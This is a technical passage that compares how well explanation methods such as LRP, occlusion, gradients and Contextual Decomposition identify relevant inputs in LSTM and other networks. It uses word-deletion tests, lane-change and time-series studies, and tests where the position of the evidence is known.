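The second half tests negative relevance. Suppose the network classifies "a slow start but a lovely film", a positive review, as negative. For the target class "positive", a good explanation gives "lovely" positive relevance and "slow" negative relevance. Deleting "slow" removes evidence against the true class, so the network may then classify the sentence correctly. If an explanation ranked "a" lowest instead, deleting that word would hardly matter and the error would remain. To do well, a method has to distinguish words that count against a class from irrelevant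 words.

This two-part design predates the work on LSTMs. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) used it on a convolutional network that classified documents of at least 100 tokens. LRP did better than the squared gradient in both parts.

### The first test and the squared gradient

The 2017 test compared LRP-all with the squared gradient and with random deletion, averaged over ten runs. It deleted up to five words per sentence by setting their embeddings to zero. LRP-all had the largest effect in both halves of the test. The 2017 paper also tried the variant of LRP that spreads the biases' share of the relevance over the neurons below. It did only slightly worse than LRP-all, so exact conservation brought no benefit.

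On the misclassified sentences, the squared gradient did worse than random deletion. Its lowest possible value is zero, which means that the score is insensitive to the word. Deleting such words changes little, whereas random deletion sometimes removes a word that counts as evidence against the true class.

Word lists in the same paper illustrate the problem. Arras and colleagues explained the class "very positive" for all 2,210 test sentences and listed the words with the highest and lowest relevances. Words such as "into", "that", "a" and "of" had the lowest squared gradients, while "wrong", "forgettable", "shame" and "nonsense" were among the words with the lowest LRP relevances. "Broken-down" and "lackadaisical" were among the words with the highest squared gradients, and "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous" were among those with the highest LRP relevances. Both methods also ranked "wall"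 in their top ten. Because the methods work so differently, this odd result may well come from the network.

The squared gradient has a second weakness, which also affects it when the most relevant words are deleted first. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, call local steepness a relatively weak proxy for the value of the score. Li and colleagues had already found an example in a simple recurrent network. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients emphasised only the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and, with high confidence, the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause.

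### Nine explanations on one scale

In their 2019 experiments, Arras and colleagues compare nine explanations: the four LRP product rules, Contextual Decomposition (CD), Gradient × Input, the squared gradient, and occlusion measured either by the class score or by the class probability. They delete a word by removing it and joining the rest of the sentence, which produces more natural text than setting the word's embedding to zero, though they report that zeroing gave similar results.

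Arras and colleagues ran LRP-prop with a stabiliser of 0.2 and the other LRP rules with 0.001. For CD, they used its inventors' code and changed one line so that the chosen phrase contained exactly one word, which they report consistently improved CD's results. Since LRP-all is their own rule, it matters that they did not handicap CD, a competing method.

The workshop paper reduces each half of the test to one number per method. It averages the change in accuracy over the removal of up to three words and places the result on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion by probability is 100:

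$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change in accuracy, counted as a fall in the first half and as a rise in the second. If random deletion lowers accuracy by 20 points, occlusion by 50 and the tested method by 48, the method is 28 points better than random deletion, compared with 30 for occlusion, and scores 93. A method that lowered accuracy by 19 points would score −3.

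The scale makes methods easy to compare but does not show the size of the effect. Falls of 2, 5 and 4.8 points would also give a score of 93. For the same reason, a score of 50 can represent different changes in accuracy in the two halves of the test.

| Explanation | Most relevant first (correctly classified) | Least relevant first (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (by probability) | 100 | 100 |
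| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (by score) | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviations are below 16 points in the first column and below 5 in the second. The top four scores in the first column are therefore too close to rank, and Arras and colleagues describe LRP-all and CD as performing on a par with occlusion. In the second column, the 13-point gap between LRP-all and CD is large compared with the standard deviations. The chapter plots accuracy after each of up to five deletions instead of computing scores, and the methods rank in much the same order.

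The most informative comparison is between the four product rules, which explain the same network and all use the epsilon rule for its linear layers. One of them nearly matches occlusion, while LRP-abs and LRP-half do no better than chance. LRP-prop does only a little better than chance, though its larger stabiliser means it was not tested under quite the same conditions. The stabiliser is unlikely to explain a gap of 82 points, since smaller values made LRP-prop unstable.

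Gradient × Input scores 66 and 31, well below LRP-all. This gap supports the prediction that the tanh functions and products in an LSTM make the two methods give different results.

However, random deletion is a weak baseline for a sentiment classifier. Deleting words found in a sentiment dictionary, such as "superb" and "awful", would probably score far above 0 without any access to the network. None of the three experiments includes such a baseline. An explanation method could therefore score 35, or even 66, by generally highlighting emotive words, while giving little information about how the network handled a particular sentence.

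### Why the scores are lower for misclassified sentences

LRP-all falls from 97 in the first half to 49 in the second. Occlusion by score, which directly measures the effect of removing each word, falls almost as far, from 96 to 50. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that LRP-all is worse at finding contrary evidence than supporting evidence. It probably has more to do with what the two methods explain than with how LRP divides it among the words.

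Both explain only the score of the true class. But a misclassified sentence is corrected only when the true class scores higher than the wrongly predicted class, and deleting a word can achieve this by raising the first score or lowering the second. Arras and colleagues explain that occlusion by probability is more informative than occlusion by score because it takes both effects into account.

A two-class example shows how much this can matter. The true class has a score of 1.0 and the wrongly predicted class has a score of 2.0, which gives the true class a probability of 0.27. Deleting word A raises the true class's score to 1.3 and leaves the other score unchanged. Deleting word B leaves the true class's score at 1.0 but lowers the other score to 0.5.

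| | True class | Rival | Probability of true class | Relevance by score | Relevance by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | | |
| Without A | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.33 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| Without B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.35 |

Occlusion by score ranks A lowest, but deleting A leaves the sentence misclassified. Deleting B, which occlusion by probability ranks lowest, corrects the error. An accurate explanation of the true class's score would still rank A lowest, since B has no effect on that score.

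This difference matters less in the first half, where the sentences start out correctly classified. Weakening the true class is often enough to make the classification wrong, because any of the four other classes can overtake it, whereas a misclassified sentence becomes correct only if the true class scores highest.

LRP could also take a rival class into account by starting its backward pass from the true class's score minus the rival's. Apart from the effect of the stabiliser, the result would be the true class's explanation minus the rival's. Arras and colleagues always start from a single class score, so their results don't show how much of the gap this would close.

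The methods rank in almost the same order in both halves, apart from the squared gradient, which falls to last place. This is reassuring, because the direction of deletion can change a ranking completely. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested three methods on image classification, replacing deleted regions with parts of training images. Integrated Gradients came first when the most influential regions were deleted first, and last when the least influential were deleted first. Their second test differs from that of Arras and colleagues, however, because it rewards a method if the prediction stays stable while unimportant regions are deleted. A method that finds irrelevant words could do well on such a test, whereas the test on misclassified sentences penalises it.

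### Occlusion is almost the test itself

The deletion test removes words, as occlusion does, but records only whether the network still chooses the true class. This similarity gives occlusion a built-in advantage, so its top position is weak evidence of its quality as an explanation. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore use occlusion as the upper reference point, calling it the brute-force way to find the inputs to which a model is most sensitive. The idea of explaining text classifiers by deleting words came from work on the same treebank. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) used deletion to measure the importance of words, and found that a bidirectional LSTM reacted more strongly to the loss of sentiment words than a one-directional LSTM or a simple recurrent network did.

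Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that no explanation can beat occlusion on two tests that delete a single word. One test checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The other compares the ranking of the words with their ranking by the effect of deleting each one alone. The result follows from the definitions, because occlusion ranks the words by exactly these effects.

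For the first test, the proof is strict only when there are two classes. With five, the word whose deletion lowers the true class's probability most may not be the one whose deletion changes the prediction. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.50. Deleting one word lowers it to 0.34, but the remaining probability is spread evenly enough over the other four classes that the true class is still predicted. Deleting another word lowers it only to 0.45, but one other class rises to 0.55 and becomes the prediction. Occlusion would select the first word, leaving the prediction unchanged. On the treebank, such cases can make occlusion slightly suboptimal even for the first deletion.

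Occlusion's guarantee no longer holds once several words are deleted, because occlusion tests each word only with all the others still in place. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". If any one of the three adjectives is enough for a positive prediction, removing just one barely changes the score, so occlusion gives all three almost no relevance.

Zhou and Shah measured the effect on a two-class version of the treebank, using RoBERTa, a language model that processes all the words of a sentence together instead of one after another. With one deletion, occlusion changed 26.4% of the predictions, the most of any method. LIME, which relies on a simple stand-in model, changed 25.5%. But when the deletions continued until the prediction changed, occlusion had to remove an average of 40.6% of the words, and LIME only 28.1%. Zhou and Shah also searched directly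 for the ranking that did best on such deletion tests, building it word by word and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The ranking they found required removing 25.2% of the words.

They also averaged the drop in the model's prediction over every number of deletions, from none to the whole sentence. The average was 0.218 for random deletion, 0.509 for occlusion, 0.682 for LIME and 0.740 for the ranking found by search. On the scale that Arras and colleagues use, LIME would score 159 and the search 179. These figures come from a different network and many more deletions, so they cannot be carried over to the LSTM, but they show that scores can exceed 100. LRP-all's score of 97 means it did about as well as occlusion over three deletions, and other rankings might have done considerably better.

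Ancona and colleagues found the same limitation with a different test, which removes a fixed number of features and compares the change in the output with the sum of the features' relevances. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that occlusion matched the change perfectly when one feature was removed, as expected, and that the agreement declined steadily as more were removed. The experiments included an LSTM trained on film reviews.

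A high score is more impressive for LRP-all and CD than for occlusion, because occlusion closely resembles the test. LRP-all and CD delete nothing and were not designed to predict the effect of a deletion. LRP-all divides up a single score from the complete sentence, yet deleting words in the order it ranked them damaged the network's correct predictions about as much as using a ranking based on deletions.

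### What the weak classifier and the true class do to the result

The network misclassifies more than half of the test sentences in the five-class task. If its accuracy on the longer sentences is similar, roughly 860 of the 1,849 are classified correctly and belong to the first half of the test, while the 990 misclassified sentences belong to the second. Both groups are large enough for a meaningful average, but the first probably has more sentences with plain sentiment words, which any reasonable explanation method should find. LRP-all achieved its 97 only on the first group.

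Low accuracy does not invalidate the test, because an explanation has to identify what the network relies on even when the network is wrong. But five-class accuracy is a crude measure of a deletion's effect. The difference between 46.3% and 82.9% suggests that many of the errors concern the strength of an opinion rather than its direction. A deletion that moves a sentence from "very positive" to "positive" can count as a complete failure although the prediction has hardly changed, while one that lowers the probability of "very positive" from 0.9 to 0.5 has no effect on accuracy if that class still leads. The test therefore gives the most weight to sentences close to a boundary between two classes.

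Once words are deleted, "accuracy" means the share of sentences for which the network still chooses the label given to the complete sentence. If "superb" is the only word of praise in a review, switching to "neutral" after its deletion is sensible, but the test counts the switch as an error. This is harmless as long as accuracy is read in that sense.

The choice of target class also limits the result. The first half of the experiment uses correctly classified sentences, where the true class is also the predicted class, so it tests the explanation a user would normally want. The second half uses misclassified sentences and explains the true class, which the network did not predict. A user could request that explanation only if they already knew the right answer. Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the predicted class to understand individual decisions, because they found LRP-all's explanations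 more helpful for the class in which the network has most confidence. Their experiments do not test whether LRP-all can find the words that led the network to a wrong prediction. One could test this by explaining the predicted class in the misclassified sentences and deleting its strongest supporting words first.

All of these figures also come from one trained network, so the reported spreads do not include variation between training runs. LRP-all might do worse on a second LSTM whose gates carried more of the evidence.

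### The cost of each method

An LSTM takes one step per word, so one pass through a text of T words takes T steps. LRP, Gradient × Input and the squared gradient need one forward and one backward pass, which takes about 2T steps. Occlusion and CD need a forward pass for every word, which takes about T² steps. For a 20-word sentence, this means 40 steps compared with 400, and for a 500-word review, 1,000 compared with 250,000.

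These counts apply to one target class. Occlusion computes the scores of all five classes each time it removes a word, so it can explain every class without extra passes. LRP needs a new backward pass for each class. With five classes and 20 words, LRP takes about 120 steps, and its advantage over occlusion shrinks from a factor of ten to a little over three. Occlusion's passes are also independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once.

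Zhou and Shah argue that speed is rarely decisive, since people mostly use explanations to debug or audit a model and can wait for the results. In their tests, LIME took 4.75 seconds per explanation, and the search took 4.37 seconds in its full version and 0.38 seconds when it kept only one partial ranking. Occlusion is therefore fast enough for a handful of short reviews. Its slowness matters when the texts are long or when someone wants to explain every prediction in a large dataset. In those cases, LRP-all gives nearly the same ranking of supporting words with a small fraction of the computation.

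## Deletion tests on other networks, and whether deletion is a sound test

LRP-all's near-tie with occlusion comes from a single sentiment classifier. Few deletion tests on other LSTMs have included LRP, and their results are less favourable to it.

### Predicting lane changes

*Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues, 2022) explains a network that predicts whether a car on a German motorway will move to the left lane, move to the right lane or stay in its lane in the next 2.5 seconds. The network reads four snapshots taken half a second apart. Each snapshot contains seven numbers for the car and for each of its six nearest neighbours: two coordinates, two velocities, the heading, and the number of lanes to the left and to the right. An explanation therefore has to divide the score among 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 inputs.

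This LSTM differs from a standard one by applying layer normalisation inside the cell. Before each sigmoid or tanh, it subtracts the mean over the layer's $H$ units from each value, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias. Wehner and colleagues use LRP-all for the products and the epsilon rule for the linear layers, as in the 2019 chapter, but the normalisation needs its own rule.

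The simplest candidate is the identity rule, which hands the relevance of each normalised value to the input in the same position. This ignores the mean. Suppose that four units have the values 4, 2, 1 and 1, whose mean is 2. Subtracting the mean leaves the first unit with 2, but all four units contribute to that result, since it equals 4 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25. The first unit's own contribution is 4 − 1 = 3, and the other three units contribute −1 between them. Wehner and colleagues propose a new rule, LRP-Ω, that takes the mean into account:

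$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(z_i - \frac{z_i}{H}\right) \cdot \frac{g_i}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

Here $z_i$ is a value that enters the normalisation, and $z_j$ and $R_j$ are the value and relevance of a unit above it. For the first unit in the example, the bracket is 3. The rule also passes the mean's relevance down to the units that make up the mean. It treats the standard deviation only as a scaling factor, much as LRP-all treats a gate, although the standard deviation, like the mean, depends on every unit.

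For the deletion test, Wehner and colleagues combined each vehicle's numbers into two features, movement and position. They drew 2,315 instances spread evenly across the three classes, kept those the network classified correctly, and measured accuracy as they occluded the most relevant features one after another. This corresponds to the first half of the film-review test, so it does not check negative relevance.

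Integrated Gradients did best, ahead of LRP with the Ω rule. LRP with the identity rule did worst: accuracy levelled off towards 50%, and after nine steps random occlusion lowered it more. But LRP was on average 10.47 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which has to compute gradients at many points along its path. Wehner and colleagues call the two methods comparable in faithfulness and choose LRP because their system explains predictions to a driver in real time. Their own result favours Integrated Gradients more than "comparable" suggests, but speed is a good reason to choose LRP.

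Wehner and colleagues attribute the lead of Integrated Gradients to saturation. The slope of a sigmoid is close to zero for inputs outside the range from −4 to 4, and that of a tanh for inputs outside −2 to 2, so gradients provide little information about a standard LSTM when the inputs to these functions lie far outside those ranges. Layer normalisation pulls the inputs back towards the middle, where gradients are informative. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same comparison on a network without normalisation. Their results suggest that the LRP rule used for the normalisation may also be a cause. Replacing the identity rule with LRP-Ω improved LRP considerably, so a still better rule might close more of the gap.

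Averaging relevance within each group of features adds some noise. The relevance of "movement" is averaged over three numbers and that of "position" over four. If the movement numbers total 0.9 and the position numbers total 1.0, their averages are 0.3 and 0.25. A test that ranks by these averages would remove movement first, although position accounts for more of the score.

The study does not contradict the film-review experiment, because Arras and colleagues did not include Integrated Gradients among the nine explanations they compared. LRP-all's result of 97 is therefore not evidence that it outperforms Integrated Gradients. The lane-change network also takes only four steps, so the test provides little evidence of how well LRP traces relevance through a long sequence.

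### Time series and computer security

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) ran deletion tests on ten datasets, including engine recordings, electrocardiograms and pedestrian counts. One of their networks had an LSTM layer of 100 units followed by an ordinary layer of the same size. They changed the time points whose relevance exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and recorded how far accuracy fell.

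They made the changes in four ways. "Zero" sets the selected points to zero, and "inverse" replaces each value with the maximum minus that value. The other two change a short stretch starting at each selected point. "Swap" reverses the order of the stretch, and "mean" replaces its values with their average. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for the LSTM network on a normalised scale, where a larger number is better.

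| Explanation | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (gradients) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

SHAP estimates the average effect of an input over many combinations of the other inputs, and DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input backwards through the network. LRP did better than random selection in three of the four columns, but worse than saliency and SHAP in all four. This is almost the reverse of the film-review result, in which gradients on their own did poorly.

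These results are hard to interpret, and Schlegel and colleagues themselves call them preliminary. They do not state which product rule they used, and they cite the original LRP of Bach and colleagues, which has no rule for gates. On the film reviews, one product rule gave 97 and another gave −3, so an unsuitable rule may explain LRP's modest score here. Even random changes lowered accuracy, so DeepLIFT's four values of exactly 0.00 suggest that the method returned nothing usable for this network.

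A deletion test by Ancona and colleagues on a two-class sentiment LSTM has a similar problem. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports that occlusion and Gradient × Input tied for first in that test, while LRP did worse. But that version of LRP also assigned relevance to the gates. Poerner and colleagues took the result as a reason to use LRP-all in their own work.

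In computer security, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) uses descriptive accuracy, which is the score of the originally predicted class after the $k$ most relevant features are removed. Unlike the accuracy used on the film reviews, it also reflects changes in the score that leave the predicted class the same. In one example, Integrated Gradients and LIME highlight markedly different parts of a piece of vulnerable program code.

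None of these studies clearly repeats the film-review test of LRP-all on a second standard LSTM. The value of the film-review result also depends on whether deletion is a sound test.

### Sentences unlike the training data

A deletion test evaluates an explanation by how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data. Poerner and colleagues object that deleting words from sentences breaks their syntax, which may introduce artefacts. For example, removing "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not a film". If the prediction changes, the network may have relied on "good", or it may respond erratically to odd sentences.

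Comparing a method with random deletion is a partial safeguard. Random deletion also breaks sentences, so a method can't beat it just by breaking them. But some deletions do more damage than others. An explanation that always ranked verbs first might score well because the network handles sentences without verbs poorly, even if the verbs had little to do with the original prediction.

In the film-review test, deleting words according to LRP-all raised accuracy on misclassified sentences well beyond random deletion. This is difficult to explain by damage to the sentences alone, because confusing the network can easily make a correct classification wrong but should rarely turn a wrong one into the single correct class out of five.

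Another safeguard is to delete inputs in two opposite orders and compare the results. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, explain networks that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They plot the score of the predicted class as they mask the most relevant genes first, repeat this with the least relevant genes first, and subtract the first area under the curve from the second. If the areas are 0.3 and 0.8, the difference is 0.5. Suppose masking itself, whichever genes it removes, lowers both areas by 0.1. They become 0.2 and 0.7, and the difference is still 0.5. The subtraction cancels this damage only to the extent that it is equal in both orders.

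Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They remove the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on shortened inputs, the shortened test inputs no longer differ in this way from its training data.

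But the retrained network may use different evidence. Suppose that "superb" and an exclamation mark always occur together in a set of reviews, and that the original LSTM relies only on "superb". A correct explanation ranks "superb" first. After that word is removed, the retrained LSTM uses the exclamation mark instead. Its accuracy does not fall, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Retraining therefore tests whether an explanation finds information that appears nowhere else in the data, whereas selectivity, as Arras and colleagues define it, concerns what one trained network uses as evidence.

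Hase, Xie and Bansal suggested a milder version in 2021, in which the network is trained on shortened inputs from the start. This deals with the mismatch without changing networks between explanation and test. It is useful to someone about to train an LSTM, but not to someone who wants to explain an existing one, such as the sentiment classifier of Li and colleagues.

### How the inputs are removed

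Arras and colleagues found that dropping words and zeroing their embeddings gave similar results. This is reassuring, but it was not guaranteed, because an LSTM still takes a step when it reads a zero embedding. On that step, the gates and the cell input depend only on the biases and the previous cell output, and the forget gate scales the old state once more. If the forget gate is 0.9 on such steps, five zeroed words reduce an earlier word's content to 59% of its size, whereas dropping the five words removes those steps.

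In other tests, the two kinds of removal do differ, and which one works better depends on the task. Poerner and colleagues used both to rank words, and checked whether the top-ranked word was where the evidence should be. For an LSTM that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, zeroing picked out the verb's subject in 86% of correctly predicted cases and dropping did so in 79%. They suggest that zeroing disturbs the syntax less because it leaves an empty placeholder. For an LSTM that classified texts made of sentences from different restaurant and business reviews, dropping did better, with 85% against 74% for zeroing.

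For numerical data the problem is worse, because zero can be a meaningful value. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a zero in a time series may itself indicate an anomaly. In the lane-change data, a coordinate of zero would move a vehicle to the origin of the map. Some replacements also reduce accuracy so much that it hardly matters which points the explanation selects. When Schlegel and colleagues inverted random time points, the accuracy of their convolutional network fell by 0.45 on the normalised scale. Selecting the points by saliency or DeepLIFT produced the same drop, and selecting them by LRP produced a smaller one, 0.39. When they instead replaced stretches of the series with their mean, the same LRP relevances from the same network produced a drop of 0.41, compared with only 0.10 for random selection.

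A sensible response is to run several kinds of removal and trust only the rankings that appear under all of them. In the LSTM table above, saliency and SHAP lead in every column, but LRP does no better than random selection in one.

### Comparing scores between networks

A deletion score depends on the network as well as the explanation. Deleting one word is enough to change the prediction of an LSTM that relies on a single word per review. An LSTM that detects the same opinion in five words keeps its prediction through several deletions, so even the best possible explanation of it gets a lower score.

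In the results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, the best version of LRP scored 1.283 on one cell-typing network, 1.085 on another and 5.140 on a third. The measure follows the raw class score, which has no fixed scale, so a network with larger class scores will tend to produce larger areas. The third score therefore does not mean that LRP explained that network four times as well as the first.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin et al., 2024) addresses this by rescaling each score using the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve on the same input and network. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the prediction over successive removals. Suppose one explanation scores 0.5 on a network where the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, and another scores 0.3 on a network where they are 0.1 and 0.35. The normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the explanation with the lower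 raw score came closer to the best possible score on its network.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. A text of 10 words has 1,024 possible sets of remaining words, which a computer can check easily, but a text of 30 words has more than a billion. A search like Zhou and Shah's can approximate the limits for longer texts. The scale on which LRP-all scored 97 is only a rough substitute, because occlusion is not the upper limit.

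This objection doesn't affect comparisons between methods on one network and one set of inputs, such as the ranking of the four product rules, because the same limits apply to every method. It would matter if someone compared LRP-all's score on the film-review LSTM with its score on another LSTM and concluded that it explained one network better than the other.

### When the metrics disagree

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied ten metrics to explanations of two LSTMs, one trained on IMDb film reviews and one on news articles. It tested LRP only on images, so the LSTM results are not evidence about LRP's quality, but they do show how much the assessment of an explanation method can depend on the metric. The table gives the results on three of the ten metrics for the film-review LSTM.

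| Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.167 | 0.832 | 0.048 |
| Occlusion | 0.169 | 0.832 | 0.049 |
| Saliency | 0.255 | 0.835 | 0.050 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.508 | 0.913 | 0.994 |
| LIME | 0.551 | 0.890 | −0.844 |

Deletion removes the most relevant words first and averages the model's remaining confidence. Insertion starts from an empty text and adds the most relevant words first. Monotonicity correlation compares the relevance of the removed words with how much the prediction varies when they change. Integrated Gradients looks excellent by deletion but mediocre by the other two measures. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to samples, looks poor by deletion but best by the other two.

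The settings may explain part of the conflict. Guo and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with ten samples per text, which is very few for fitting a model with a weight for each word of a long review. With ten samples, LIME ranked last of the eight existing methods by deletion on the film reviews, but third on the news articles. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, LIME beat occlusion by a wide margin over many deletions.

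A flaw in the theory of Guo and colleagues reveals a deeper reason. They prove that one explanation can be the best by all ten metrics at once, assuming that its relevances correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal for every collection of word sets. From this assumption they infer that removing a set of words with a larger total relevance always has at least as large an effect, but redundant words can make this impossible.

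Consider a review with four important words. A and B are redundant, so removing either alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 1. Removing C or D lowers the score by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. To match the effects of single removals, C needs more relevance than A, and D more than B, so C and D together need more than A and B together. But removing A and B has a larger effect than removing C and D, so no assignment of relevances can match all the effects. An explanation that ranks C or D first does better when the test deletes one word, and one that ranks A and B first does better when it deletes two. No improvement in explanation methods would remove this disagreement, because it comes from the network's use of redundant words.

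Averaging over many metrics does not settle the matter either, because the average can count one property several times. Guo and colleagues rank the methods by each of ten metrics and then average the ranks, but four of the metrics remove the most relevant inputs first and differ mainly in how they add up the result. Two of these four give nearly identical scores on the film-review LSTM, both 0.798 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.517 and 0.521 for DeepLIFT. It is more informative to decide which property matters for the purpose and report the metric that measures it.

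### Choosing rules by their deletion score

DeepFaith, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, came first or joint first on average in all twelve of their tasks. It is a network trained to produce explanations. Its training examples are explanations from other methods that passed a filter based on the same ten metrics, and part of its training maximises a correlation of the kind that several of those metrics measure. Its high scores therefore show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence that its explanations are good in any sense beyond those metrics.

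Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a deletion score, the difference between the two areas, to compare LRP with Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and other methods, and then to select the best combination of LRP rules for each network. They tested three cell-typing Transformers, which process all their inputs together instead of step by step. LRP scored best on all three, but the best rules varied. One way of handling the attention layers scored 1.283 against 1.198 on the first network, but 0.945 against 1.085 on the second.

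The rules selected for the second network include the half rule, which splits the relevance of products equally and which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit partly to the 2019 chapter. On the film-review LSTM, the same rule did no better than chance. A product rule can therefore score well in deletion tests on one architecture and fail on another, so LRP-all's success on an LSTM doesn't indicate how well it would do on networks whose products work differently.

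Choosing rules this way is reasonable, but the highest score tends to overstate how good the chosen combination is. If ten combinations are equally good and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the one that scores highest will on average look about 0.15 better than it is. Measuring that combination again on new inputs removes this bias.

If masking has side effects, such as a strong response to zeros, selecting rules by their deletion score favours rules whose relevances reflect those side effects. Testing on fresh inputs does not correct this, because the same side effects occur there. The score also depends only on the order of the relevances, so a researcher who uses it to select rules is optimising for selectivity and needs another kind of experiment to test fidelity.

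The score of 97 for LRP-all on the LSTM is better evidence, because Arras and colleagues proposed the rule in 2017 from an argument about gates, before they compared it with the other product rules. A bad score would have counted against that argument. However, someone who adopts LRP-all because of the score can't also cite it as independent confirmation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested LRP without masking. They simulated cells with 128 genes, whose influences on one another they had set themselves, and trained a network to predict the effects of disturbing one gene. LRP's relevances for the disturbed gene identified its direct targets modestly but significantly better than chance ($p$ = 0.001). The relevances did not show whether the effects were positive or negative. However, the known influences were those of the simulator, which the network had learned imperfectly. The network's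 error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average disturbed cell. Some of the mismatch between the relevances and the simulator's influences may therefore arise because the relevances accurately reflect wrong influences that the network had learned.

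## Tests where the position of the evidence is known

In a deletion test, the network processes sentences with words missing. Researchers can instead use complete inputs in which they already know where the evidence should be, and check whether the relevance peaks there. This tests where the relevance falls, but not whether each part receives the right amount. Testing the amount requires a task with a known numerical answer.

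### Documents spliced from different sources

Poerner and colleagues tested explanations on "hybrid documents". They split the texts of a test set into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them again ten at a time. Each sentence keeps the label of the text it came from. The network classifies the hybrid document, and the explanation assigns each word a relevance for the predicted class. The explanation scores a hit if the word with the highest relevance comes from a text labelled with that class. For example, if only one sentence comes from a forum post about electronics and the network classifies the document as "electronics", the top word should be in that sentence.

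Poerner and colleagues used Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on twenty topics. For each collection they trained a standard LSTM that reads in both directions, three other recurrent networks and a convolutional network. The LSTMs correctly classified 96.5% of ordinary Yelp reviews and 73.0% of ordinary forum posts. The researchers discarded hybrid documents to which a network gave a class that none of the sentences came from, because no hit was possible. These made up less than 0.1% of the Yelp documents and 14% to 20% of the forum documents.

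Every sentence in a hybrid document is intact, although the document as a whole makes little sense. The labels are the weak point, because a positive review may contain a complaint such as "the soup was cold". If that complaint leads the network to classify the hybrid document as negative, an accurate explanation ranks "cold" as the most relevant word, but the test counts this as a miss because the word came from a positive review.

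### Finding the subject of a verb

The second test by Poerner and colleagues leaves the text unchanged. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the children with the telescope are home". The network reads the words before the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Poerner and colleagues trained an LSTM with 50 units on part of a set of 1.58 million Wikipedia sentences, and it predicted the number correctly in 99.0% of the test sentences.

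When the prediction is correct, the explanation scores a hit if the subject has the highest relevance. In "the link provided by the editor above", followed by "encourages", the subject is "link". Under a looser measure, any noun with the predicted number counts, including "editor". This measure can also be applied to wrong predictions, on the assumption that a noun of the wrong number caused the error. It then tests whether an explanation identifies the words behind a wrong prediction, which the film-review experiments did not test.

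The table gives the percentage of hits for the LSTMs. All the explanations start from the score of the predicted class.

| Explanation | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject (correct predictions) | Noun of predicted number (wrong predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 55 |
| LRP-all | 91 | 79 | 86 | 52 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 | 52 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 46 |
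| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 | 46 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 93 | 74 | 63 | 39 |
| Gradient × Input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 46 |
| Size of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 | 19 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66 | 25 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

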